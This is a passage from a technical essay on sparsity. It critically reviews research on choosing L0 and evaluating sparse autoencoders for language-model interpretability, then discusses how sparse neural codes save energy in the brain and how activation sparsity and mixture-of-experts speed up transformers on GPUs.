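In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present in a token, and that an autoencoder with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. Their simplest example has two orthogonal features, A and B, each with strength 1 when present. Only A is present in 40% of inputs, both are present in 40%, and neither is present in 20%. The autoencoder has two latents, but only one can be active at a time.

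With one latent pointing at A and the other at B, the autoencoder rebuilds A perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it can rebuild only one of them, and the squared error is 1. Now tilt the first latent towards B, so that it points along 0.6A + 0.4B, rescaled to length 1:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error, latent points at A | Error, latent tilted towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
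| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| **Average** | | **0.4** | **0.154** |

The tilted latent is wrong for both kinds of input, but its average error is less than half as large. Training minimises error, so it tends to produce the mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at B in this example. If it can move as well, mixing can reduce the error further, to zero. When the first latent stays at A and the second points halfway between A and B, the first reconstructs A alone exactly and the second reconstructs the pair exactly. The result is a local code for combinations of features, with no latent for B itself. A language model has far too many combinations for each to get its own latent, so its autoencoder can only learn partial mixtures.

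A more general proof covers any number of features at right angles. Suppose a latent for A tilts towards B by a small amount, ε. When both features are present but the limit excludes B's latent, the tilt recovers some of B and reduces the error by about 2ε. When A occurs alone, the tilt increases the error by about ε². For ε = 0.1 and features of strength 1, the error falls by 0.198 in the first case and rises by 0.010 in the second. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error whenever some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder may use, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

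The experiments show the same thing. In one, five features were each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2, and the first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each mixed in part of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in a negative part of it instead. Similarly, in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

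The proof doesn't explain the negative mixtures, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it does. It compares cases in which both features are present with positive strength, so it always predicts a tilt towards the missing feature. The difference is probably due to the bias terms, which the proof leaves out. A decoder bias can add an average amount of the common feature to every reconstruction, and latents for features that rarely occur with it can then subtract that amount.

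A larger experiment used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. In an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. Yet its error was 2.73, while an autoencoder built by hand from the 50 true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing between them by their sparsity–reconstruction curves would therefore mean rejecting the correct one, so the rule that sparser is better at equal error does not hold below the true L0.

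### When L0 is too high

Setting L0 too high causes a different problem, because the autoencoder can then reconstruct an input perfectly in several ways. Suppose two latents have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If both have an activation of 0.625, their contributions sum to exactly (1, 0), although neither latent points that way. The reconstruction error is already zero, so minimizing it does not favor a latent that points along (1, 0).

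In the 50-feature experiment, setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low, since an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 still learned many latents correctly. It was also easier to correct during training. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 ended with the correct features, while those that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. Starting high is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

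### Finding the right value in a language model

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixing with a measure that doesn't require that number, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents represent unrelated features, their directions should be nearly at right angles. If both also contain a component of size γ from a third feature, their cosine similarity rises to γ², which is 0.09 when γ is 0.3. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

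They then trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents and a range of L0 values on a few layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested these on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks in which a simple classifier uses only a few latents, such as 16. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, close to where the similarity between decoder directions was lowest. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they recommend an L0 of 200 to 250, or 0.6% to 0.8% of the latents. Most public autoencoders in the collection they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

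That survey covers many models and layers, but the recommended value comes from a few layers of two small models, so the claim that most public autoencoders are too sparse is an extrapolation. The evidence against low values is also stronger than the evidence for any single correct value. A related measure, based on how decoder directions line up with the model's activations, rose steeply at low L0 in every layer but was sometimes almost flat at higher values. By this measure, some latents appeared to have become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others had become more mixed. A high L0 also harmed JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a threshold for each latent, much less than BatchTopK ones. There may therefore be a range of reasonable values.

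An autoencoder with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none.

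When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all occurrences, so the autoencoders missed a smaller share of occurrences than of features.

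Superposition probably explains the difference from the 50-feature experiment, where all the features were at right angles and so didn't interfere with one another. The 3,200 features overlapped heavily, and 20 were present at once in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. At an L0 of 200, Gemma 2 2B would have one active feature for every eleven or twelve dimensions, so the artificial test may be harder than the real task.

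### Do latents carry single concepts?

On real models, researchers can still test whether a latent distinguishes between concepts that people have labelled. For each concept in a data set, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They measured overlap as the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among Gemma 2 2B's own units and about 18% among the latents of the 16,000-latent autoencoder. That is an improvement, but an 18% overlap still means that at least 18 of each concept's top 80 latents were the same for all four.

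A unit can respond to two concepts at clearly different strengths, so they also scored how well each unit's activations separate the concepts. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own units | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
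| 16,000 latents, L0 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The sparser autoencoder scores higher on every data set, but it is also four times as wide, so the comparison can't separate the effect of L0 from that of width. The score also favours rarely active latents. A unit gets 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a latent that is active only once in the data set always gets 1.

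The labels also limit the test. A latent for sport responds to both nouns and verbs in sports reports, so it counts as shared between parts of speech even though it has one clear meaning. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) uses no labels. For each latent, it takes pairs of images that activate the latent and compares which latents are active for each image. If one image activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other activates 1, 2, 5 and 6, two of the six latents are active for both, so the pair scores 0.33. The latent's score is the average over many pairs. A latent for bird wings should score well because the images that activate it also tend to contain beaks and feathers.

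They tested this on autoencoders for three vision models. In 16 of 18 settings for DINOv3, the scores had a correlation above 0.75 with an older measure of how similar a latent's images are. Agreement was less consistent for CLIP. Latents with high scores responded to visibly coherent sets of images, while one with a score of 0.05 responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food.

The score is hard to use for choosing the best L0, because L0 affects it directly. Any two images that activate a given latent share at least that latent, so if exactly 10 latents count as active for each image, the score can't fall below 1/19, or 0.053. With 64, the minimum is 1/127, or 0.008. A sparser autoencoder therefore has an advantage unrelated to meaning, which a fair comparison would have to correct for.

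### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents in trained autoencoders are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is surprising in a code designed to be sparse. These latents may account for some of the overlap between parts of speech, since a latent that is strongly active on a third of all tokens is likely to rank near the top of the list for every part of speech. If such latents are a flaw in training, a lower L0 or a stronger penalty might seem a good way to remove them.

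Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations and are not an accident of one training run. They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions of its dense latents, those with an activation frequency above 0.1, from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones.

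Many frequently active latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is active for almost every token.

The removal experiment shows only that the autoencoder needs the dense latents to rebuild the activations, not that they mean anything. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. In layer 25, one latent is active on 16% of tokens and affects the model's predictions for tokens starting with R. Removing others changes how spread out the model's predictions are over possible next tokens.

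One kind of dense latent supports the defence of dense latents but complicates the idea that each latent has one meaning. These latents seem to stand for whichever topic is active, so their meaning changes from text to text. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions, its continuations moved towards the topic from the same text. For the pairs with the clearest effects, a language model judging which latent a continuation matched was unsure in only 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts.

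Dense latents also take up part of L0. Fifty latents that are each active on 30% of tokens add 15 to L0, which is a large share of an L0 of 50 but a small share of an L0 of 200. In the 50-feature experiment, setting L0 too low did the most damage to latents for frequent features, so forcing dense latents out of an autoencoder may spread their content over many other latents.

### Comparison with random baselines

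Good scores are weak evidence of learning if an autoencoder that has learned almost nothing also gets them. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with three kinds that had some parts kept at or near their random starting values. The first had a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions never changed. The second had a frozen encoder, which largely fixes which tokens activate each latent. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

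The results for BatchTopK with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Classification from one latent | Classification from five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

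Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while the language spoken there stays French. In an automated interpretability test like the one used for the Sparse Transformer, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

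Saying that the baselines "match" full training is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on classification from one latent in 21, and on causal editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest overall, is also much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a limit of 0.6 still allows a lot of learning.

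Its encoder is also free to learn, and the interpretability score depends on which texts activate a latent, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The causal editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored only slightly higher, at 0.55. In layer 19, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so the test reveals little about any of the autoencoders there.

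The criticism of single-latent classification is harder to answer. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder scores 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one and 0.50 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 latents, at least one will probably correlate with almost any given concept. This also weakens Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's check on the right L0, which used a similar test, although they compared fully trained autoencoders with one another.

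Testing single latents could miss concepts that autoencoders represent with groups of latents, but Korznikov and colleagues note that people label and edit latents one at a time. They also report that using five latents widens the gap between autoencoders and the best baseline only to between 3% and 8%. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, and suggest that new designs should clearly beat these baselines.

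### Autoencoders and simple probes

The most practical comparison is between sparse autoencoders and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples of a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that two 2025 studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than such supervised methods. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model's behaviour, and even simple methods outperformed autoencoders. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks and gave research on them a lower priority.

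A probe has an advantage over an autoencoder because it learns from labels for the concept it has to detect and can use everything in the activations. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance loses the other 15%, some of which may matter for the task.

Autoencoders do better when compared with the model's own units. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make models lose one concept while keeping others. Two methods that selectively weakened activations worked better on latents than on the original units, one in 38 of 40 comparisons and the other in all 40. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. Latents therefore seem to separate concepts better than ordinary units do, but only careful interventions benefit from this.

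Defenders of sparse autoencoders have two replies to the results on probes. One is that an autoencoder needs no labels, so it can suggest features that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only find a concept that someone has already named. The other is that the autoencoders may have been too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier evidence that autoencoders with a low L0 do worse on practical tasks, and they found the same. Repeating the comparisons with an L0 of around 200 would show how much of the gap between autoencoders and probes is due to excess sparsity.

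## Do sparser activations save computation and energy?

A neuron uses more energy when it fires than when it is silent, so a brain with limited energy has a reason to keep most of its neurons silent. But if nearly all are silent, the population can form few patterns, and the silent neurons still use energy. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, studied what fraction of active neurons lets a population represent the most for the energy it uses.

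### The most efficient density

Suppose a silent unit costs 1 and an active unit costs r, and each unit is active with probability p, independently of the others. The average cost per unit is 1 − p + rp, or 1 + (r − 1)p. The most information a unit can carry is its entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative of H(p)/(1 + (r − 1)p) to zero gives

ln((1 − p)/p) · (1 + (r − 1)p) = (r − 1) · H(p)

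After substituting the formula for H(p), all the terms that contain p ln p or p ln(1 − p) cancel. What remains is ln p = r · ln(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)ʳ

This has no simple solution for most values of r, but it is easy to solve numerically:

| Cost of an active unit, r | Most efficient density | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at density 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
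| 3 | 32% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.049 | 0.020 |

A code can also be too sparse. With r = 100, a density of 0.1% yields only 0.010 bits per unit of energy, about half as much as the dense code, because most of the energy goes to units that are almost never active.

Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, derive the same condition from a more general result. For units with any number of states, the most efficient code uses a state of cost E with probability e^(−βE), where β is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the silent state costs 1 and the active state costs r, their probabilities are 1 − p = e^(−β) and p = e^(−βr), so p = (1 − p)ʳ. If cost rises linearly with firing rate, the most efficient distribution of rates is exponential, the shape that Willmore, Mazer and Gallant found in three areas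 of the macaque visual cortex.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also point out that maximizing information per unit of energy suits an animal exploring at leisure, but a cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information quickly and may do better with a denser code. With r = 10, a unit carries 1 bit at density 0.5, compared with 0.65 bits at the most energy-efficient density. Noise also changes which density is best, and Levy and Baxter modeled neurons without noise, as *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* notes.

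### What an impulse costs

The formula needs an accurate estimate of r to be useful. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated r for the human cortex by counting molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. One impulse uses about 2.4 billion of them, mostly because of the currents it triggers in other neurons. Maintaining a neuron's resting voltage uses about 0.86 billion a second. If an active neuron fires ten impulses in 200 milliseconds, it uses about 140 times as much energy as a resting neuron does in that time. Lennie estimates that r is more than 100 and that the most efficient density is about 3%.

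The brain's energy supply separately limits how many neurons can be active at once. Lennie calculated that the energy left over from other uses supports an average of 0.16 impulses per neuron per second. If active neurons fire 50 times a second and the rest are silent, only one in 312 can be active at once, or 0.3%. More generous assumptions raise the average to 0.94 impulses per second, enough for about one neuron in 53. So if 3% of the neurons in one region are active, most of the cortex has to be quieter. This limit may be too strict, since Willmore, Mazer and Gallant recorded firing rates above earlier limits of this kind. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, the rat cortex study Lennie built on, predicted that up to 15% of neurons would be active at once.

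Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) reach a very different result in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, with 30% to 40% of neurons active. They estimate r at 1.3 to 2.1, but they define it as the energy used for signalling divided by the fixed energy use, so 1 must be added to their r before it goes into the formula above.

Two assumptions make Wang and colleagues' ratio so low. They assume that an active neuron fires only three or four impulses a second, which is an average rate for cells in the chick retina. They also include the energy used by ten glial cells, which support neurons, in each neuron's fixed energy use, whereas Lennie's figures for the human cortex imply about one glial cell per neuron. If we keep Wang and colleagues' energy figures per impulse and per cell but use 50 impulses a second and one glial cell per neuron, the ratio rises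 to about 80 and the most efficient density falls to 4%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast a neuron must fire to count as active. If "active" means firing strongly, both sets of energy figures put the most efficient density at a few per cent.

### Which multiplications a zero removes

On a computer that multiplies every number, including zeros, r is 1 and sparsity saves nothing. If a program skips zeros, the amount it can save depends on when their positions are known.

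In a gated feed-forward block whose input has D numbers, each hidden unit has D weights in each of the gate, up and down projections, so it takes 3D multiplications per token. If the gate's output for a unit is exactly zero, the computer can skip the unit's 2D multiplications in the up and down projections. It still has to do the D multiplications in the gate to find out that the output is zero, so an active unit takes three times as many multiplications as an inactive one.

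If a fraction s of the gate's outputs are zero, the number of multiplications in the block falls by a factor of

3/(3 − 2s)

as Lomeli and colleagues calculate.

| Gate outputs that are zero | Reduction in multiplications |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5× |
| 75% | 2.0× |
| 90% | 2.5× |
| 99% | 2.94× |
| 100% | 3× |

Going from 90% to 99% zeros cuts the number of active units tenfold but removes only 15% of the remaining multiplications. In a plain block with two matrices, the first matrix accounts for half of the multiplications, so skipping zeros can at most halve the total.

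### Finding the zeros early

Gate-based skipping follows this scheme. In models with SiLU, which have almost no exact zeros, it treats gate outputs below a threshold as zero.

Input-based skipping instead drops small entries from the vector that enters each matrix. Each dropped entry removes a whole column of weights. This works for all three matrices, so dropping half the entries halves the multiplications, and the savings have no threefold limit. But the dropped entries aren't really zero, so the outputs change. Szatkowski and colleagues consider this the most practical of the approaches that need no predictor, because their models tolerated it about as well as masking the gate, at least up to about 30 billion parameters.

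Predictor-based skipping adds a small network that predicts which units will matter before the block computes anything. If the predictor takes 5% of the block's computation and correctly rules out 90% of the units, the total falls to 15% of the original, a 6.7-fold reduction. This method can use the sparsity of the intermediate vector, which tolerated the most masking in the tests of critical sparsity, without first doing the two-thirds of the block's work needed to compute that vector in full. But the predictor has to be trained, and the block skips any important unit the predictor misses.

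Skipping activations that aren't zero worsens a model's predictions more as sparsity rises. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for TEAL, an input-based method, using perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better). They also tested adding a learned constant to each layer to replace some of what the skipping removes. The constant becomes part of the layer's bias, so it adds almost no computation at run time.

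| Model | No skipping | 50% skipped | 50%, repaired | 60% skipped | 60%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |

At 50% sparsity, the repair reverses roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the increase in perplexity, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues applied TEAL to every token, but its designers exempt some prompt tokens, so these figures may make TEAL look worse than it is in normal use.

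Training a model to produce zeros works better. Lomeli and colleagues took partly trained models and replaced SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and equal to SiLU for positive ones. They then continued training, adjusting an L1 penalty until the model reached a chosen sparsity. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, 89% of the gate's outputs became zero and the loss rose by 0.68%, which reduces the block's multiplications by a factor of 2.48. At the same loss, a 75% sparse version needed half the multiplications of a dense block, while TEAL and top-p masking reduced them by a factor of only 1.4. The extra training is substantial, since models with a 90% sparsity target needed 30 to 55 more tokens per parameter just to return to the loss they had before the change.

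The same researchers got past the threefold limit by reducing the computation in the gate. They replaced its weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices plus a fixed matrix that passes one input number to each unit. This left the gate with fewer weights, so they widened the other two projections to keep the block's total size the same. With this gate and 89% zeros, the block needs 5.8 times fewer multiplications than a dense one, and the loss is 0.93% higher.

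Measured speed rose less than these counts suggest. On a GPU processing one token at a time, the feed-forward blocks of a 5.8-billion-parameter model with 90% sparsity ran 2.06 times faster with the ordinary gate, compared with a theoretical 2.5, and 3.31 times faster with the gate that needs less computation, compared with a theoretical figure of about 6. On a CPU, the whole model ran 1.53 times faster with the ordinary gate and 1.88 times faster with the other.

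### Why GPUs are slow at sparse operations

A GPU multiplies matrices quickly by dividing the result into tiles and computing many tiles at once, each with its own group of threads. Each group loads a block of weights and reuses it for many tokens, on circuits built for small dense multiplications. Scattered zeros disrupt this because tokens with different active units need different weights and can't share a block. The program also has to record which activations are nonzero and fetch weights from scattered places in memory. Standard sparse routines can therefore be slower than dense ones even when they do far less arithmetic.

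Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA tried to remove part of this overhead in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. An established format called ELLPACK, or ELL, stores each token's nonzero activations next to one another, along with their positions. Suppose a token has the activations

(0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 2)

ELL stores the values 3, 5, 2 and the positions 2, 5, 8. Packing them this way requires the whole row, but the row is split across several tiles, which separate groups of threads compute independently. The GPU therefore has to either make the groups wait for one another or write out the full row and pack it in a separate step. Both options take extra time, which reduces the time saved by sparsity.

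The new format, TwELL (short for tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile separately. With tiles of four units, the first tile stores the value 3 and its position, and the second stores the values 5 and 2 and their positions. Each tile also stores the number of values it holds, here 1 and 2. The program that computes the gate can pack the tiles before it writes anything to main memory. A second program then goes through each token's list of active units. For each unit, it computes the up projection's output, multiplies it by the gate's output and adds the unit's contribution to the result, without ever storing the full up projection.

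Training needs a different format because the number of active units varies so much between tokens. The researchers store tokens with few active units compactly and put the others in an ordinary dense matrix. Like the format that Zhu and colleagues developed, this one saves memory by storing fewer activations for the backward pass, but it also lets the computer skip much of the arithmetic.

### Speed, energy and memory

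The researchers trained models with ReLU in the gate and a mild L1 penalty on the activations. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 hidden units per block. Without the penalty, an average of 911 units (16%) were active for each token. With it, an average of 29 (0.5%) were active, and average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks hardly changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%.

They compared sparse models using the new programs with dense ones of four sizes, on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs:

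| Parameters | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse | Forward speed | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

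Memory use rose in the largest model because the sparse version processed more tokens at once, which probably also explains part of its increase in training speed. The energy savings closely match the time savings. For example, a model that runs 20.5% faster takes 17.0% less time, and its energy use also falls by 17.0%. The GPU saves energy mainly by finishing sooner, whereas a brain saves energy directly with each impulse it doesn't fire.

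The researchers conclude that the benefits grow with scale. The average number of active units did fall, from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. But the models differ only in depth, and all use the same output layer to score about 49,000 possible tokens. That layer contains about a fifth of the parameters in the smallest model and a twentieth in the largest. Skipping inactive units can't speed it up, so some of the improvement with size would have occurred even if sparsity had stayed the same. Wider models could behave differently.

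### From 31 times fewer units to 20% more speed

The penalty left the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 31 times fewer active units than it had without one, and 194 times fewer than a block in which every unit is active. The gain in speed is so much smaller because most of the model's work doesn't depend on which units are active. The published layer sizes and a text length of 2,048 tokens give roughly this division of the multiplications:

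| Part of the model | Share of multiplications | Can the zeros remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down projections | 39% | Yes |
| Gate projection | 19% | No |
| Attention | 35% | No |
| Output layer | 6% | No |

Removing nearly all of the 39% would make the model about 60% faster if every multiplication took the same time. The actual speedup is smaller because the remaining sparse multiplications can't use the GPU's fastest circuits efficiently.

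Reducing the number of active units from 911 to 29 removes only about 6% of the model's multiplications, because a program that skips zeros could already skip 84% of the work in the up and down projections at 911. But this reduction determines whether the sparse programs save time. They ran more slowly than the dense ones on the model trained without a penalty, which had 911 active units. On another version with 108 active units (1.9%), they were only 1.9% faster and used practically the same energy. At 29 active units they were about 18% faster. On this hardware, a feed-forward block with 90% zeros, which looks very sparse by most standards, would probably gain nothing when many tokens are processed together.

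Sparsity sped up training more on the RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper GPU, than on the H100. Dense operations take about twice as long on the RTX PRO 6000, but several of the sparse operations run faster.

### Where quality starts to fall

The researchers report that performance declines when fewer than 0.5% of the units are active. Their recommended penalty leaves 0.51% active in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, just above that level. With a penalty 1.5 times as strong, speed increases by 25.5% and accuracy falls from 46.4% to 44.8%, though the researchers describe this as essentially no drop in task performance. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in a version with plain blocks, from 46.6% to 44.7%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

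Even the recommended penalty raised the prediction loss by 1.9%, from 2.255 to 2.297, a change the reasoning tasks may be too coarse to show. This comparison is with a dense ReLU model. A dense SiLU model, the more usual choice, had a loss of 2.240 and an accuracy of 47.1%, so switching from it to a sparse model would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

More than 30% of the units were dead under the recommended penalty, so part of the sparsity came from the network becoming narrower. Nudging the weights of dead units back towards random values after each training step revived nearly all of them. The average number of active units stayed at 29 while accuracy rose to 46.6%, so sparse training can probably be improved further.

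The remaining activity was uneven, in a pattern that recalls Barlow's advice to use the fewest impulses for the most common inputs. Tokens that usually come before a predictable next token, such as "doesn" or the parts of common web links, activated the fewest units. More informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text, which have little context before them.

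### Processing many tokens at once

When a language model writes for one user, it produces one token at a time, and the GPU spends most of that time reading weights from memory. Skipping an inactive unit saves time because the GPU doesn't have to read its weights. But companies that serve many users process requests together, so that the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The GPU then has to read the weights of every unit that is active for at least one token.

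This set grows quickly. If each unit is active for 10% of tokens, independently of the others, B tokens together need a fraction 1 − 0.9ᴮ of the units. Lomeli and colleagues measured the fraction in their 5.8-billion-parameter model, which they had trained for 90% sparsity:

| Tokens processed together | If independent | Unrelated prompts | Consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 26.5% | 18.6% |
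| 8 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 25.8% |

In practice, tokens share more active units than they would if their activations were independent, especially tokens from the same text. This overlap helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. But most of the saving disappears for large batches of unrelated requests.

Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, found the same pattern in OPT-66B, a large ReLU model, although its early layers stayed sparse even in large batches because fewer than 1% of their units were active for any one token. The researchers focused instead on attention, where each request has its own stored context, so the model can skip different attention heads for different requests without losing the savings. Combining this with skipping units in the feed-forward blocks where that still helped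 made generation up to 2.2 times faster in large batches.

The Sakana AI and NVIDIA method still works on batches of thousands of tokens because it gives each token its own list of active units instead of using one list for the whole batch. This preserves the saving in arithmetic but loses much of the efficiency of dense multiplication, so the models have to be very sparse before there is any gain.

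### Sparsity in blocks

Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this difficulty because they skip whole blocks of units. The router selects experts before any of them run and needs only one short calculation per expert, so these models have no equivalent of the gate's threefold limit. The GPU can then group the tokens that go to the same expert and process each group with ordinary dense multiplication. *SVDP* (2026) notes that skipping whole blocks outperforms skipping single units when many tokens are processed together.

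The activation ratio of a mixture-of-experts model is the fraction of its experts that are active for one token. It is 25% for Mixtral-8x7B and 6.25% (8 of 128) for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some researchers instead use the fraction of parameters that are active, which is higher because every token also uses the attention layers and other shared parts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters per token, or 10%.

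Neither ratio is an activity ratio in the sense used for single units, because an expert counts as active when the router picks it, even if many of its units then output zero. If 6.25% of the experts are active and 90% of their units output zero, about 0.6% of all the hidden units are active.

A low activation ratio reduces arithmetic more reliably than it reduces memory use. The system has to keep all the experts available, since the router might send a token to any of them. As before, it also has to read more weights when it processes more tokens together. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently over the 128 experts, 64 tokens together would use about 98% of them. Each token would still pass through only eight, so the saving in arithmetic would remain.

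Using a fixed number of experts is less flexible than sparsity in single units. A typical router gives every token the same number of experts, however obvious the next word is, and the designers have to choose that number before training. Smaller experts let the router select units more finely. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* mentions a design called PEER with more than a million experts of one unit each, which removes most of the difference between choosing experts and choosing units.

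The two kinds of sparsity can also be combined. Lomeli and colleagues started with a model that uses two of its eight experts per token and has a loss of 1.981. Switching to one expert halved the computation in the feed-forward blocks and raised the loss to 2.073 after further training. Keeping both experts but using a penalty to make 88.6% of their gate outputs zero raised the loss slightly less, to 2.064, and reduced multiplications by a factor of 2.4, according to the formula for gated blocks. A milder penalty produced 59% zeros, a loss of 2.014 and a reduction by a factor of 1.65. In this small model, sparsity inside the experts saved more multiplications for the same loss than using fewer experts did, but it is much easier to save time on a GPU by removing a whole expert.

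## Do sparser codes generalise better?

One intuition is that overlap between codes helps a network generalise. In the earlier example of the tiger and the lion, shared units carried over what an animal had learned about one to the other. The opposite intuition is that codes should be separate, because an animal that has learned to eat one kind of berry shouldn't eat a poisonous one that looks similar.

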